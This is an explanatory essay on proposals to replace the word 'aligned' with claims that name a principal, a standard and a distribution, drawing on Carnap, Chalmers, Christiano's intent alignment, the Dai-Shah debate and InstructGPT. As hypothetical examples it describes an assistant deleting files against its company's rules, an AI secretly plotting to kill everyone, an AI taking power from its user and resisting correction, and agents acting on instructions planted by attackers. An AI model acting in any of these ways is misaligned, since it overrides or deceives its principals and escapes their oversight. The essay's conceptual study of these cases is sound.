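# Proposals to Replace "Aligned" with Claims That Say to Whom, to What Standard and Under Which Conditions

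## What "aligned" leaves unsaid, and what it means to replace a concept

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. The adjective "aligned" has spread well beyond the field. Companies call a new model "aligned", critics call another "misaligned", and readers take both words as verdicts on the model, like "safe" or "broken". But the word leaves out whom the system serves, what counts as serving them, and in which situations the good behaviour holds. Since 2018, researchers and philosophers have proposed definitions, scores and wordings that fill in some or all of these gaps.

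Suppose a company builds an assistant that manages files for office workers, and its rules require the assistant to ask for a second confirmation before deleting anything from a shared drive. A user tells it to delete the old backups on that drive immediately, without asking questions, and it does. The assistant followed the user's order but broke the company's rule. Two people may agree on every detail of what happened and still disagree about whether the assistant is aligned, because one has the user in mind and the other has the company in mind. The question has no answer until somebody names a principal, which is the person or group whose wishes or interests the system is there to serve.

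Even when a claim names the user, the verdict depends on a standard for what counts as serving the principal, which could be following their instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or moral values. Suppose one of those backups held the only copy of the user's accounts. The user told the assistant to delete it and intended to free some space, but keeping the accounts was in the user's interest. Now suppose the assistant has asked for confirmation on each of the previous ten thousand requests and skips that step only when a message sounds urgent. A tester who types politely and one who types impatiently will report different things about the same software. A claim about the assistant therefore also needs a distribution, meaning the situations it covers and how often each comes up.

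An alignment claim must include a principal, a standard and a distribution before it can be true or false. These items are called indices, and a claim that includes them explicitly is an indexed claim.

### One-place and many-place words

Logicians sort predicates by how many things they apply to. "Is made of copper" applies to one thing, "is taller than" relates two, and "gives" relates three (a giver, a gift and a recipient). Problems arise when a predicate relates two things but English lets the speaker name only one. For example, a building is on the left side of the road only for someone travelling in a particular direction, but "it's on the left" is a complete sentence that doesn't mention the direction.

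*2-Place and 1-Place Words*, a 2008 blog post by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes an artist called Fred who paints pulp magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman. Fred sees nothing odd in this because he assumes the monster can tell that human skin is nicer than slimy scales. He treats attractiveness as a function of one argument, the woman, when it is a function of two, the woman and whoever is judging her, and the monster may not share Fred's tastes.

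Yudkowsky adds that the situation can be described equally well by giving Fred and the monster each their own one-place function. The woman then scores 5 on Fred's function and 0.01 on the monster's, and everyone, including the monster, can accept both figures. Currying, a programming technique named after the mathematician Haskell Curry, connects the two descriptions. The function plus takes two numbers, so plus(2, 3) is 5. If plus is curried, it can take the 2 alone and return a new function that adds 2 to any number, so giving that new function 3 returns 5. The same technique works for functions with more arguments, so a seven-place function that has received four arguments becomes a three-place function.

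Alignment fits this pattern with four places:

Aligned(system, principal, standard, distribution)

Filling the last three slots turns "aligned" into a one-place word, true or false of any given system. An engineer at the file company may use the word this way, with the company as principal, its written rules as the standard and ordinary office use as the distribution. The user fills the slots differently. Both find "aligned" perfectly clear and easily miss its vagueness, because they filled the slots long ago and no longer notice them.

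Yudkowsky doubts that sticking to one definition is enough to avoid confusion. He thinks people also have to notice whether each use of a word has filled its slots or left them open. Stipulating a definition of "aligned" would therefore prevent confusion only for readers who remember which slots it fills.

### How the word lost its object

The earliest uses of "aligned" in AI included the missing parts. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, wrote that a machine's utility function (the formula by which it ranks outcomes) "may not be perfectly aligned with the values of the human race". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit with which Yudkowsky is associated, quotes the passage in *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. Russell specified both what was to be aligned and what it was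 to be aligned with. He applied the word to a formula that a designer writes down, whereas later speakers apply it to the whole system.

The shortening from "aligned with human interests" to "aligned" came early. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), which sets out MIRI's research programme, uses both terms in one sentence to define a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. In a footnote to that sentence, Soares and Fallenstein suggest that more careful wording might refer to the interests of sentient beings, since they would not want to benefit humans at the expense of animals, or of sentient machines if anyone builds them. The next paragraph gives "aligned with" a third object, describing an architecture that can at least be "aligned with some end goal", which could be any goal.

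The 2014 definition was more careful than its short form suggests. Soares and Fallenstein used "reliably" to require that agents behave as intended even in situations their programmers never envisioned, and they give an example of why tests alone won't show this. In 2002, Bird and Layzell tried to produce an oscillator with a genetic algorithm, a search method that breeds and mutates candidate designs. The resulting circuit oscillated by using the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio and amplifying signals from nearby computers, so it would have had nothing to amplify in a room without them. The definition therefore covered an enormous range of situations, and it applied only to machines smarter than people. Anyone who now calls an office chatbot "aligned" is using the word without either condition.

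"Aligned" replaced an earlier term. Yudkowsky used to write about "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI. According to a reader's comment that the linguist Mark Liberman quotes and endorses in *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment* (2025), Yudkowsky switched at some point because the technical meaning was far enough from the ordinary one to confuse people. Liberman finds an almost exact precedent for "alignment" in sociology. In 1976 Randall Stokes and John Hewitt used "aligning actions" for the apologies, excuses and disclaimers with which people patch up awkward situations. Their alignment meant either fitting one person's conduct to another's or fitting conduct to what a culture expects, so each sense specified what was fitted to what. Liberman thinks the cultural sense is exactly what AI researchers now mean.

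In *Alignment*, an earlier post on the blog *Language Log*, Liberman (2025) describes "alignment" as an old word that has been gaining new meanings and broader uses for decades, and suspects that the game Dungeons & Dragons helped. In the 1974 edition, a character's alignment was lawful, neutral or chaotic. A second axis, from good to evil, followed within three years and gave players nine combinations. "Lawful good" describes a knight's personal trait without specifying anyone or anything the knight is aligned with. One of Liberman's readers recalls that the term came from an older war game, *Chainmail*, where a creature's alignment told players which army it would fight for. If that recollection is right (the reader couldn't place the source), the word's meaning changed in the game as it did in AI, from a relation to a side to a property of the creature or system itself.

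Liberman also searched scholarly texts for "alignment" and got about 19,000 hits for 1970–1974 and 1.22 million for 2010–2014. To allow for the growth of the database, Liberman compared these with hits for the ordinary word "results", which went from ten times as common as "alignment" to noticeably less common. It is hard to believe that more papers contain "alignment" than "results", so the search engine's estimates must be rough. They also combine uses of the word for gene sequences, car wheels and moral values, and its relative frequency drops after 2014, just when AI researchers were adopting it. The counts support a long rise across many fields, but we can learn very little about AI from them. The call for papers that prompted Liberman's inquiry is better evidence that the word's meaning has widened. It came from the AAAI conference, a large annual AI meeting, whose special track on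 "AI alignment" covers preference modelling, security against attackers, interpretability, governance and public participation.

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, point out that "alignment" evokes moral harmony between machines and human values in public and policy talk, while in technical work it usually means narrow proxies, such as training a system on a model of which outputs people prefer. A developer can use the broad sense in an announcement and retreat to the narrow one when questioned. They coin the term "glosslighting" for this, from "glossary" and "gaslight", and stress that it needs no intent to deceive, because mixed audiences and the usual institutional incentives will produce it anyway. Their argument about alignment is more about what the word permits than about what particular developers have done. They also recall that when AI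 programs consisted of hand-written logic, unintended behaviour was called a bug. A bug is a departure from what the developer intended, so the term doesn't raise the question "for whom?". Saying that the file assistant has a bug would therefore leave out the user's side.

### Carnap's explication

Philosophers call the deliberate repair of a word like "aligned" conceptual engineering, which means assessing and improving concepts rather than describing those already in use. They usually trace it to Rudolf Carnap, whose *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) describes a method he called explication, which replaces an inexact concept (the "explicandum") with a more exact one (the "explicatum").

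To replace a concept, one first uses examples and informal remarks to pick out which use of the word is at issue and for what purpose, according to *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Carnap. For instance, the logician Alfred Tarski's definition of truth covers true sentences but not true friends. One then proposes the new concept, for which Carnap gives four requirements.

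- Similarity: in most cases where people used the old concept, they can use the new one.
- Exactness: the new concept comes with explicit rules of use that connect it to other well-defined concepts.
- Fruitfulness: it helps people state many general truths, such as laws or theorems.
- Simplicity: it is as simple as the other three requirements allow.

These criteria do not carry equal weight. Simplicity mostly breaks ties, and a large enough gain in fruitfulness outweighs a loss of similarity. Carnap's example is "fish", which in its everyday sense included whales because they live in the sea. Zoologists found that animals living in water have few other properties in common, whereas cold-blooded vertebrates that keep their gills for life have many, so they adopted a concept that covers only the second group and excludes whales. A recent example, from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's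 *Explication*, is "planet". In 2006 the International Astronomical Union required a planet to orbit the Sun, to be massive enough for its gravity to pull it nearly round, and to have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Of the nine familiar planets, only Pluto did not meet all three conditions.

Carnap liked a test of exactness from the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess, by which one expression is more precise than another if it admits only some of the other's reasonable interpretations and no new ones. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reverses the two expressions, evidently by mistake.) "Aligned with the user's instructions" is more precise than "aligned" on this test, because every reading of the longer phrase is also a reading of the shorter one, but not vice versa. Almost any qualifier makes an expression more exact in this way.

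Carnap's most instructive example is heat. People first sort things into "warm" and "cold", then compare them as "warmer" or "colder", and finally measure their temperature. Each step lets them state more than the one before. People also use the new concept to correct the old one. Carnap imagines entering the same moderately heated room twice, once from an overheated room and once from the cold outdoors. The room feels warmer the second time, but the thermometer shows no change. People then say that the room felt warmer but wasn't, because the everyday word has taken on the scientific meaning.

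The proposals since 2018 to replace "aligned" also include sorting, comparing and scoring, but temperature had two advantages that "aligned" lacks. Thermometer readings nearly always match how hot things feel, so people had reason to trust them when the two conflicted. Temperature is also a single quantity, whoever measures it. A score for how well the file assistant serves the user and a score for how well it serves the company measure two different things, and a better instrument won't combine them into one.

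Carnap's own main project shows what to do when an old concept turns out to be two. Scientists say that evidence E "confirms" a hypothesis H. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how Carnap separated a pair of meanings, both relative to a probability measure P:

- E absolutely confirms H if P(H | E), the probability of H given E, lies above some fixed threshold.
- E incrementally confirms H if P(H | E) is greater than P(H), the probability H had beforehand.

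The two meanings of "confirms" can disagree. Suppose a hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.95, and the evidence lowers it to 0.90. With a threshold of 0.8, the evidence confirms the hypothesis in the absolute sense, even though it counts against it. In 1945 the philosopher Carl Hempel had shown that a few obvious-looking principles about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap argued that some of the principles hold for one meaning and some for the other, and that the absurdity comes from mixing them. He later admitted that he had blurred the same distinction in parts of the book's first edition. Both definitions also include a probability function P, so making "E confirms H" exact meant making it relative to P as well as to E and H.

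Carnap held that a concept has no single correct explication. Several can coexist for different purposes, and which one works best is a practical question. This helps with a word that has as many legitimate users as "aligned". It also means that nobody can defend a definition of alignment by claiming that it captures what the word really means.

### Does this change the subject?

The best-known objection came from the British philosopher Peter Strawson in 1963. Strawson argued that typical philosophical problems concern concepts people use outside science, and that to answer them with rules for an exact scientific concept is "not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject". For example, a new definition of "free" designed for laboratory use doesn't help someone who wonders whether anyone ever acts freely.

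Strawson also posed a dilemma. To show that a new concept is worth having, we must explain how it relates to the old one, which requires a fairly exact grasp of the old one. But if we have that grasp, it is unclear why we need to replace the old concept.

Carnap replied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that many of these problems exist only because ordinary language is vague and ambiguous, and that nothing of value is lost when a more precise language removes them. Carnap also denied that everyday English has any special authority, since people could have grown up with quite different languages, and precise languages developed out of ordinary ones so gradually that any border between them is arbitrary. As for the dilemma, Carnap's first step requires only enough practical understanding of the old concept for people to know roughly which cases they mean, just as zoologists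 could point at fish before they could define them.

This reply works well for the dispute over whether the file assistant is aligned, full stop. Once both sides have said whom they mean, the dispute is over and nothing is lost. The reply works less well for the worry many people have when they hear "aligned", which is roughly whether they can rely on the system and whether it is on their side. A developer might replace that question with the share of test prompts on which a model followed the company's written policy. This measure is exact and may be useful to the developer. But a member of the public who asked the original question is not the principal in the new one, and the policy may not be the standard that person cares about. Strawson's complaint seems fair in such a case, because an indexed claim can be true and precise without answering the question its audience asked.

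### Redefine, qualify or drop

Writers can address the vagueness of "aligned" in three ways. They can give the word a fixed definition, as MIRI did in 2014 and the AI researcher Paul Christiano did in 2018. Under Christiano's definition, now called intent alignment, an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Writers can also keep the word and add qualifiers, as in "aligned with the company's written rules in ordinary office use". Or they can drop the word and report what happened, as in "the assistant deleted shared files without asking when a user told it to hurry".

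Redefining "aligned" invites what LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni describe as glosslighting, which is using a familiar word while keeping a narrow technical meaning to fall back on. A careful redefinition supplies that meaning, and the more respectable the meaning is, the easier it is to defend. Qualifiers avoid this problem only while they stay attached to the word, and the founding definition dropped them within a sentence. Whether other words have kept their qualifiers in public use can be checked against the historical record.

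The case for dropping the word "aligned" draws on work about verbal disputes, in which people agree on the facts and differ only over how to describe them. William James told of a man who circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing in front of it, beside it and behind it. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression in it means. For example, two people might disagree over whether Michael Jordan is tall because one is comparing him with academics and the other with basketball players.

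Chalmers's test for such cases is to ban the contested word and see whether any disagreement remains. Without the word "aligned", everyone in the file assistant case agrees that the assistant carried out the user's order and broke the company's rule. They may well still disagree about whether a user's order should override a company's rule about shared files, and a definition of "aligned" won't settle that. The dispute was partly verbal and partly about authority. Chalmers also describes a variant, the subscript gambit, which replaces the contested word with numbered ones. If "aligned₁" means aligned with the user's instructions and "aligned₂" means aligned with the company's rules, the assistant is aligned₁ but not aligned₂, and the parties still have to decide which of the two matters for shared files.

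The test has limits, because some words may be so basic that people can't state their disagreement without them. Chalmers's example is a language whose only moral term is "good". The 2014 definition replaces "aligned" with "reliably pursues beneficial goals", and replacing "beneficial" in turn soon leads to "good". When the standard is moral value itself, dropping "aligned" will not make the claim much clearer.

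Chalmers also grants that words sometimes matter in their own right. "Torture" and "terrorism" carry condemnation, so a community that applies them to an act will treat the act differently, even when the question of whether they apply looks verbal. Wording also affects what contracts and laws require. "Aligned" carries approval in a similar way. A company that stops using it loses that approval while its competitors keep it, and a critic who gives up "misaligned" loses a short and forceful complaint. Speakers therefore have more reason to avoid dropping the word than to avoid any other repair, even though dropping it is the simplest.

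Carnap's four requirements are the test for every proposed repair. To meet the similarity requirement, a proposal should agree with most of the clear verdicts people already give and stay close to the worry that made them ask. It should also be exact enough that two people with the same facts about a system reach the same verdict. To be fruitful, it should support general statements that someone can check, such as predictions of how a system will behave in untried situations. Carnap ranks simplicity last, but it deserves more weight here than it gets in zoology, because a claim about a commercial product has to keep its meaning when people who never read the definition repeat it.

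## Christiano's definition: an AI aligned with an operator H

Christiano, who later ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, published his definition in April 2018. He wrote that an AI A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". The alignment problem is then the problem of building powerful AI systems that are aligned with their operators. This definition includes a variable, H, for the person the AI is aligned with, whereas MIRI's earlier phrase "beneficial goals" did not specify who benefits.

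Christiano's model is a human assistant who tries as hard as they can to do what H wants. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, miss a bad side effect because they know too little about the world, or not realize H would mind a side effect because they know too little about H. They may even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano still counts them as aligned with H because he uses the word to describe the assistant's motives, not their knowledge or ability. Learning more about H would make the assistant better at the job but no more aligned.

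A file assistant deletes a backup that holds the only copy of the user's accounts. Under Christiano's definition, the assistant was still aligned with the user if it had no idea the accounts were there. If it noticed them, expected the user to be horrified, and deleted them anyway to finish the task sooner, it was not aligned. The disk ends up the same in both cases, so nobody can determine from a list of deleted files whether the assistant was aligned.

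Very simple systems fall outside the definition. Christiano thinks that if an assistant can't recognise or communicate with H, it may be meaningless to ask whether it is aligned with H. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, gives the example of software that recognises handwritten digits. It is useful, but nobody would say it is trying to help.

### Apples and oranges

Christiano counts an AI A as aligned with H if A is trying to do whatever H wants, even if A is mistaken about what that is. Suppose A believes that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H really prefers oranges. A is still aligned, because it is trying to get what H wants and apples are its best guess. Philosophers call this the *de dicto* (about what is said) reading of "A is trying to do what H wants". On the *de re* (about the thing) reading, the sentence would be false, because H wants oranges and A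 is trying to get apples.

The difference shows when somebody tells A that H wants oranges. An assistant that aims to get whatever H wants will switch to oranges, while one that just wants to get apples will carry on. An aligned A would also consider whether to ask H first, weighing how much the choice matters to H, how confident A already is, and how annoying the question would be. A can get this wrong and still be aligned, for instance if it stays silent because it misjudged when it may interrupt.

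On this reading, an aligned AI can still make very large errors, so calling an AI "aligned" doesn't guarantee that it is safe. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime writer on AI risk, had pressed Christiano about an AI that generally works out what its user wants but fails to realise that the user objects to "mindcrime", which is harm to conscious minds simulated inside a computer. Christiano answered that this AI is trying to do what the user wants and has made a moral error. By contrast, an AI that secretly plots to kill everyone can't be trying to do what the user wants, because it keeps the plot secret knowing that the user doesn't want it. But Christiano added that an AI could in principle kill everyone, even secretly, through an honest mistake, and that any sensible definition of alignment would have to allow for this.

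### What the definition leaves open

Christiano calls his own definition "extremely imprecise" and expects a more precise concept to emerge once the research has made progress. The definition is imprecise partly because nobody knows quite how to apply "trying" to a machine. Christiano thinks it is a mistake to infer a system's motive from the objective that its developers trained it on. He points out that evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but very few of them try to maximise it.

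He considers "what H wants" an even bigger problem. In the discussion after publication, he explained that he meant "want" in an idealised sense, closer to what H truly values than to what H would say today. Dai replied that in ordinary speech both "want" and "values" refer to what people currently think they want, so readers would keep misunderstanding Christiano. The idealised sense can differ greatly from the ordinary one. Christiano had earlier described an AI that pursues a person's long-term values so effectively that it takes power away from that person in the short term, to expand faster and keep them safe. He would call this AI aligned, though not "corrigible", the field's word for a system that lets people correct it or switch it off.

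The definition names H as the principal and gives a rough standard, "what H wants", but it doesn't specify a distribution. It also adds a requirement about motive, which the four-place formula has no place for.

Dai found a case where that omission matters. The case is an AI with two components, a faithful imitation of a person who sincerely wants to help H, and a superintelligent "oracle" that answers the imitation's questions. The imitation isn't very careful, and it asks a question that sets the oracle working towards something destructive. Shah first called this a failure of competence, since the imitation meant well. When Dai asked about the system as a whole, Shah said that it had no single motive, but that if pressed he would call it a failure of motivation. Christiano said that the combined system is not aligned in situations where the imitation would ask such questions. Dai concluded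 that alignment in this sense belongs to a system together with a situation, and asked what it would then take to call an AI aligned without qualification, a question that can only be answered by specifying a distribution of situations.

The definition also doesn't allow for degrees of alignment. Dai suggested calling an AI "X% aligned" if, with unlimited computing power, it would achieve X per cent of the greatest physically possible value. Christiano objected that unlimited computing power removes most of the difficulties he wanted the word to cover, and that the score would give no information about how the AI behaves on a real machine. But he had no formal definition of his own, and he acknowledged that there may be no sharp line between success and failure.

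Nor does the letter H settle who the operator is. One company may build a system and another may run it, while an employee types the instructions. If H is a whole group and its members disagree, "what H wants" may not pick out anything. (Later proposals deal with several principals at once.)

### The dispute over what the word should cover

Shah gave the best-known defence of the definition. Researchers had usually split the task of building AI that does what people want into definition and optimisation, first specifying the desired behaviour exactly and then building a system that produces it. Christiano's definition suggests splitting the task into motivation and competence instead, first getting the system to try to help and then making it good at helping.

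Shah preferred this split mainly because a powerful optimiser pursuing a slightly wrong definition can produce terrible results, whereas a well-meaning but incompetent helper will probably cause smaller problems. People also provide an example of good motivation. Shah could imagine a human who is trying to help him, but not one who could work out the best possible behaviour for his goals, let alone carry it out. The split also leaves room for the AI to ask questions along the way, which is awkward if the definition has to be finished first. Researchers had already worked on definition and optimisation for a long time, with many negative results and few positive ones. Shah admitted that the new split was informal, that little work had used it, and that many researchers would expect any sufficiently intelligent system to act as an optimiser anyway.

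Dai thought this explanation was excellent but objected that the definition moves problems he considered urgent out of "alignment" and into "competence", which suggests that they matter less. These problems can arise even when an AI is trying to help. It might give people power so quickly that their moral judgement can't keep up, or sincerely offer them moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. It might also lack the great skill needed to protect their values from manipulation by other AIs.

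Dai also pointed to a clash with existing usage. Arbital, a reference site where people close to MIRI wrote about the subject, used "AI alignment" for the whole research topic of making sufficiently advanced AI produce good outcomes. If Christiano says he is optimistic about an approach to alignment, a reader who learned the word there will think he means a much larger problem. Christiano disputed how much this mattered in practice, because nearly all of MIRI's work seemed to him to fit the narrow sense too.

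Christiano agreed that it is bad to use a definition to raise or lower the priority of research, and said he shouldn't have written that he liked the broader definition less because it includes problems that are much less urgent. He kept his own definition because he thought these are different problems that people should be able to discuss and compare separately. Later in the same discussion, he decided that his original wording had reflected his view after all, and the sentence is still there.

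Most of the disagreement between Christiano and Dai would remain under Chalmers's test of banning the contested word, because a better definition of "alignment" wouldn't bring their guesses about the world any closer. Christiano put the chance of AI becoming solidly superhuman within 20 "subjective years" at more than a third, and guessed that in those scenarios misalignment would destroy about 20 per cent of the value of the future. That is an expected loss of roughly 0.3 per cent a year. He thought that work on how society's values change might be ten times less cost-effective. Dai rated the risk that well-motivated AI corrupts human values about as high as the risk from badly motivated AI, and put both above 20 per cent if superhuman AI arrives in that time. He also counted some 20 full-time researchers on motivation and, as far as he knew, none on the corruption of values.

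Dai and Christiano nearly settled the part of their dispute that was about words. Dai proposed keeping "alignment" for the broad topic and calling the narrow one "motivation". Christiano replied that most people who say "alignment" already mean the narrow topic, so the narrow topic should keep the word, and he asked whether "beneficial AI" would do for the broad one. Dai liked this option best, provided that everyone switched. Not everyone did, and Christiano eventually stopped trying to redefine "alignment" on its own and added a qualifier, calling the narrow topic "intent alignment".

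### Why A is trying, and whether it succeeds

Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI risk, later pointed out that A could be trying to do what H wants for different reasons. A might share H's values, or it might want only paperclips and work for H to earn a wage that it spends on them. Christiano's definition counts A as aligned in both cases. His comparison with a human assistant doesn't distinguish them either, since most assistants would quit if they weren't paid.

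Barnett thinks the distinction explains why people disagree so much about how hard alignment is. Making an AI share someone's values may require an almost perfect match, if small differences become enormous once a powerful system acts on them, whereas trade requires only circumstances in which both sides gain. He expects that AIs living under a system of law would mostly find it safer to earn money than to seize it, and would want to protect the legal order they rely on. The pessimists, among whom he counts Yudkowsky, think that AIs far cleverer than humans would no more need to trade with people than people need to trade with ants.

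The two AIs may do identical work as long as H pays. They act differently when the money runs out, someone else offers more, or theft becomes easier than work. Finding out which AI one has therefore requires asking how it would act in situations that haven't come up yet, and Christiano's definition doesn't specify which of those situations count.

A contributor to an alignment forum exposed another gap by asking what to call an AI that is trying to achieve H's goals, whether or not H intends it to. The contributor distinguished four possibilities, and the replies suggested names for most of them.

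| | What H wants A to do | H's true goals |
|---|---|---|
| **A intends it** | Intent alignment | No settled name; one reply suggested "goal alignment" |
| **A achieves it** | "Outcome alignment", according to one reply | "Outcome alignment", as the questioner understood the term |

In the backup case, the user wants the assistant to delete the backups, and the user's goals are to free up the disk and keep the accounts safe. An assistant that tries to delete everything but finds the disk locked belongs only in the top left cell. If it succeeds, it also belongs in the bottom left cell, and the accounts are lost. An assistant that sets the accounts aside and deletes the rest belongs in the right-hand column.

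One reply doubted that what people want differs from what their goals are. Another answered with the example of an employer whose goals include having their parents well looked after, but who doesn't intend an employee to look after them. Christiano's idealised sense of "want" blurs this distinction, because the more H's wants are idealised, the more they resemble H's true goals.

The term "outcome alignment" doesn't separate work on alignment from work on making AI more powerful, because a more capable AI can usually produce better outcomes. Its defenders accept this and argue that people ultimately care about outcomes. In a later exchange, one critic found it odd to call an AI aligned if it "might desperately crave murdering all of us" and behaves only because it wouldn't get away with it. Such an AI can still count as outcome-aligned. Intent alignment excludes it but includes a well-meaning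 AI that causes a catastrophe by mistake. Most people would hesitate to call either system "aligned".

### What became of H

People began to leave H out of the definition almost immediately. Shah's defence of it already describes the goal as AI systems that do what "we" want, and Christiano used similar wording in his replies. When the podcast host Daniel Filan asked Christiano in 2021 what alignment was, the principal in his answer changed from the listener to humanity. He specified intent alignment and first explained it as the AI "trying to do what you want it to do". A few sentences later he called a system intent aligned if it is trying to do what we want, and his example of a bad case was an AI that works at cross purposes to humanity because it wants paperclips.

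The change is harmless in that example because an AI that wants only paperclips fails every possible H. It matters for the office assistant because "we" includes both the user who wanted the files deleted immediately and the company that wanted a second confirmation.

Of the later papers that cite Christiano, *Truthful AI* (2021) stays closest to his wording. It uses alignment to mean aligning a system's goals and motivations with those of "its principal", who plays the role of Christiano's H. An aligned AI therefore need not be truthful, because its principal may want to deceive other people. The paper also repeats that a system may intend to help and fail, but for most of the discussion it assumes that an aligned system does help in practice.

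Two papers are less specific about H. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), which is about how training data shapes a model, defines "intent alignment" as a system trying to do what "a human" wants. That human could be anyone, and the paper openly leaves aside whose purposes should guide the machine. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a textbook-style survey, defines alignment as AI systems doing what "we" want and continuing to do so as they become more capable. This definition includes neither an operator nor a motive, although the survey lists whether the AI is "even trying to do the right thing" as one of several subproblems.

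*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) gives a reason for leaving motive out of the definition. It first quotes a common definition on which an AI's goals, values and behaviours should match what its "human creators or operators" intended. It then notes that scientists still don't know what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any, so much research uses the shorter "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". Christiano raised much the same difficulty about "trying". This is a fair reason to leave out motives, but it doesn't justify leaving out whose intentions count, as the shorter definition also does.

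Other definitions in use in 2026 leave out the operator and also differ from Christiano's in other ways. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, describe a common usage on which an AI is aligned if it does what "we" want, and misaligned insofar as its output falls short of the most competent output possible. On that usage a clumsy translation is a small misalignment, whereas for Christiano it is a lack of skill. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophy paper, collects several more definitions. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call goals misaligned if they are undesirable "from a human perspective", and Joe Carlsmith writes of unintended behaviour that comes from problems with the system's objectives. Leonard Dung does specify a party, but he chooses the system's designers rather than its operator.

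Later work is most likely to specify a principal when it can't proceed without one. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) deals with agents that operate a computer for a user and may encounter instructions planted by an attacker, for example on a web page. Detecting a misaligned action requires knowing whose instructions count, and here they are the user's. As in Christiano's definition, an action can fail and still be aligned if it is a genuine attempt to advance the user's goal. But the action must also have no unauthorised or undesired consequences. Deleting the accounts while sincerely trying to help would therefore be misaligned here, although it is aligned under Christiano's definition.

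These papers show that authors who cite Christiano sometimes change H, but a handful of papers is too few to show how the whole field writes.

### How it does on Carnap's requirements

On similarity, the definition gets some clear cases right, since it counts a scheming AI as misaligned but not a helpful, clumsy one. It is less useful for addressing the main worry behind most people's questions about alignment, which is whether they can rely on the system. Christiano's definition covers whether the system is trying to do what they want, and other terms are needed to describe its reliability.

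Christiano's definition is more exact than "aligned" alone, because it excludes every reading on which good results are enough. But people who know all the facts of a case can still disagree about the verdict, as they did over the oracle. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy raised a similar difficulty about inverse reinforcement learning, a technique in which an AI infers what people want from how they behave. She asked whether an AI that infers something entirely wrong, because its assumptions about human behaviour are bad, is still trying to do what the user wants. Shah said that the AI in the case as Kosoy described it is not, though he could see the fuzziness. Yet the assistant who bought apples also guessed wrong, and it counts as aligned. The definition doesn't specify how wrong a guess about H's wishes must be before the AI counts as having a different aim. Shah thinks that such cases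 are rare and that the answer is usually fairly clear to anyone with enough information.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds that intentions are easy to reconstruct after the event. Unless someone establishes the intention independently of the outcome, people can call almost any harm "unintended" and blame it on misalignment. Christiano's definition is also open to the opposite abuse, because a developer whose system has done damage can nearly always say that the system was trying to help and made a mistake. To prevent both, someone would have to write down beforehand what H wants and what would count as evidence that the system isn't trying to help.

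The definition's strong point is its fruitfulness. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) shows why motive can matter even when behaviour looks fine. It proposes using aligned AI systems to help align their successors, and assumes that an aligned model will "try its best" at this. Safeguards that only stop a misaligned model from doing severe harm don't provide that assurance, because the model can do poor work without doing anything they would block. Shah later found another use for the definition. An AI that is trying to help a person should keep track of what that person cares about and try to learn more, as AIs do in a formal model called an assistance game. He hoped that intent alignment could produce this behaviour without the game's unrealistic assumptions, such as that a person's preferences are fixed and known to that person. These are reasons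 to expect certain behaviour from a well-motivated system, but they become checkable predictions only when someone can measure whether a system is trying.

The definition is also simple enough that most people can repeat it after hearing it once. But a small change in wording can remove H. "The AI is trying to do what we want" sounds like the same definition and is just as easy to remember, and nothing in the grammar prompts anyone to ask who "we" are.

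## Reporting whose judgments a model was trained on

When a company trains a model on human feedback, "what we want" becomes whatever the people giving the feedback chose. A developer can therefore replace "aligned" with a report of who those people were and what it asked them to look for. OpenAI published an unusually full report of this kind in March 2022. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), including Christiano, presented InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that is better at following instructions. They wrote that their procedure aligned it to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)", and not to any broader notion of human values.

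### Whose preferences went into InstructGPT

GPT-3 learned to predict the next piece of text on a web page, which isn't the same as doing what a user asks. Ouyang and colleagues changed its behaviour in three steps. First, paid labellers wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Labellers then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

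The reward model gives each answer a single number. The difference between two answers' numbers is the log odds that a labeller will prefer the higher-scoring one, so a difference of 0 means an even chance and a difference of 1 means a chance of about 73 per cent. The scale combines all the labellers' choices, so if half of them like blunt answers and half like gentle ones, the reward model can learn that opinion is divided, but not which labellers prefer which kind.

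Under the heading "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues list the groups who influenced the training data:

- The labellers, about 40 contractors from the freelance site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI, wrote the model answers and did the ranking.
- The researchers, and through them OpenAI, wrote the instructions and answered the labellers' questions in a shared chat room.
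- OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts, by typing them into a test page called the Playground. Some of those prompts also reflected what the customers' own users wanted.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" points out that the interests of OpenAI's customers and those customers' users can conflict. For example, a customer may want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want. The paper also says that the customers don't represent everyone whom language models affect. OpenAI had chosen customers from a waiting list that started with its own employees, so the list favoured people in their networks.

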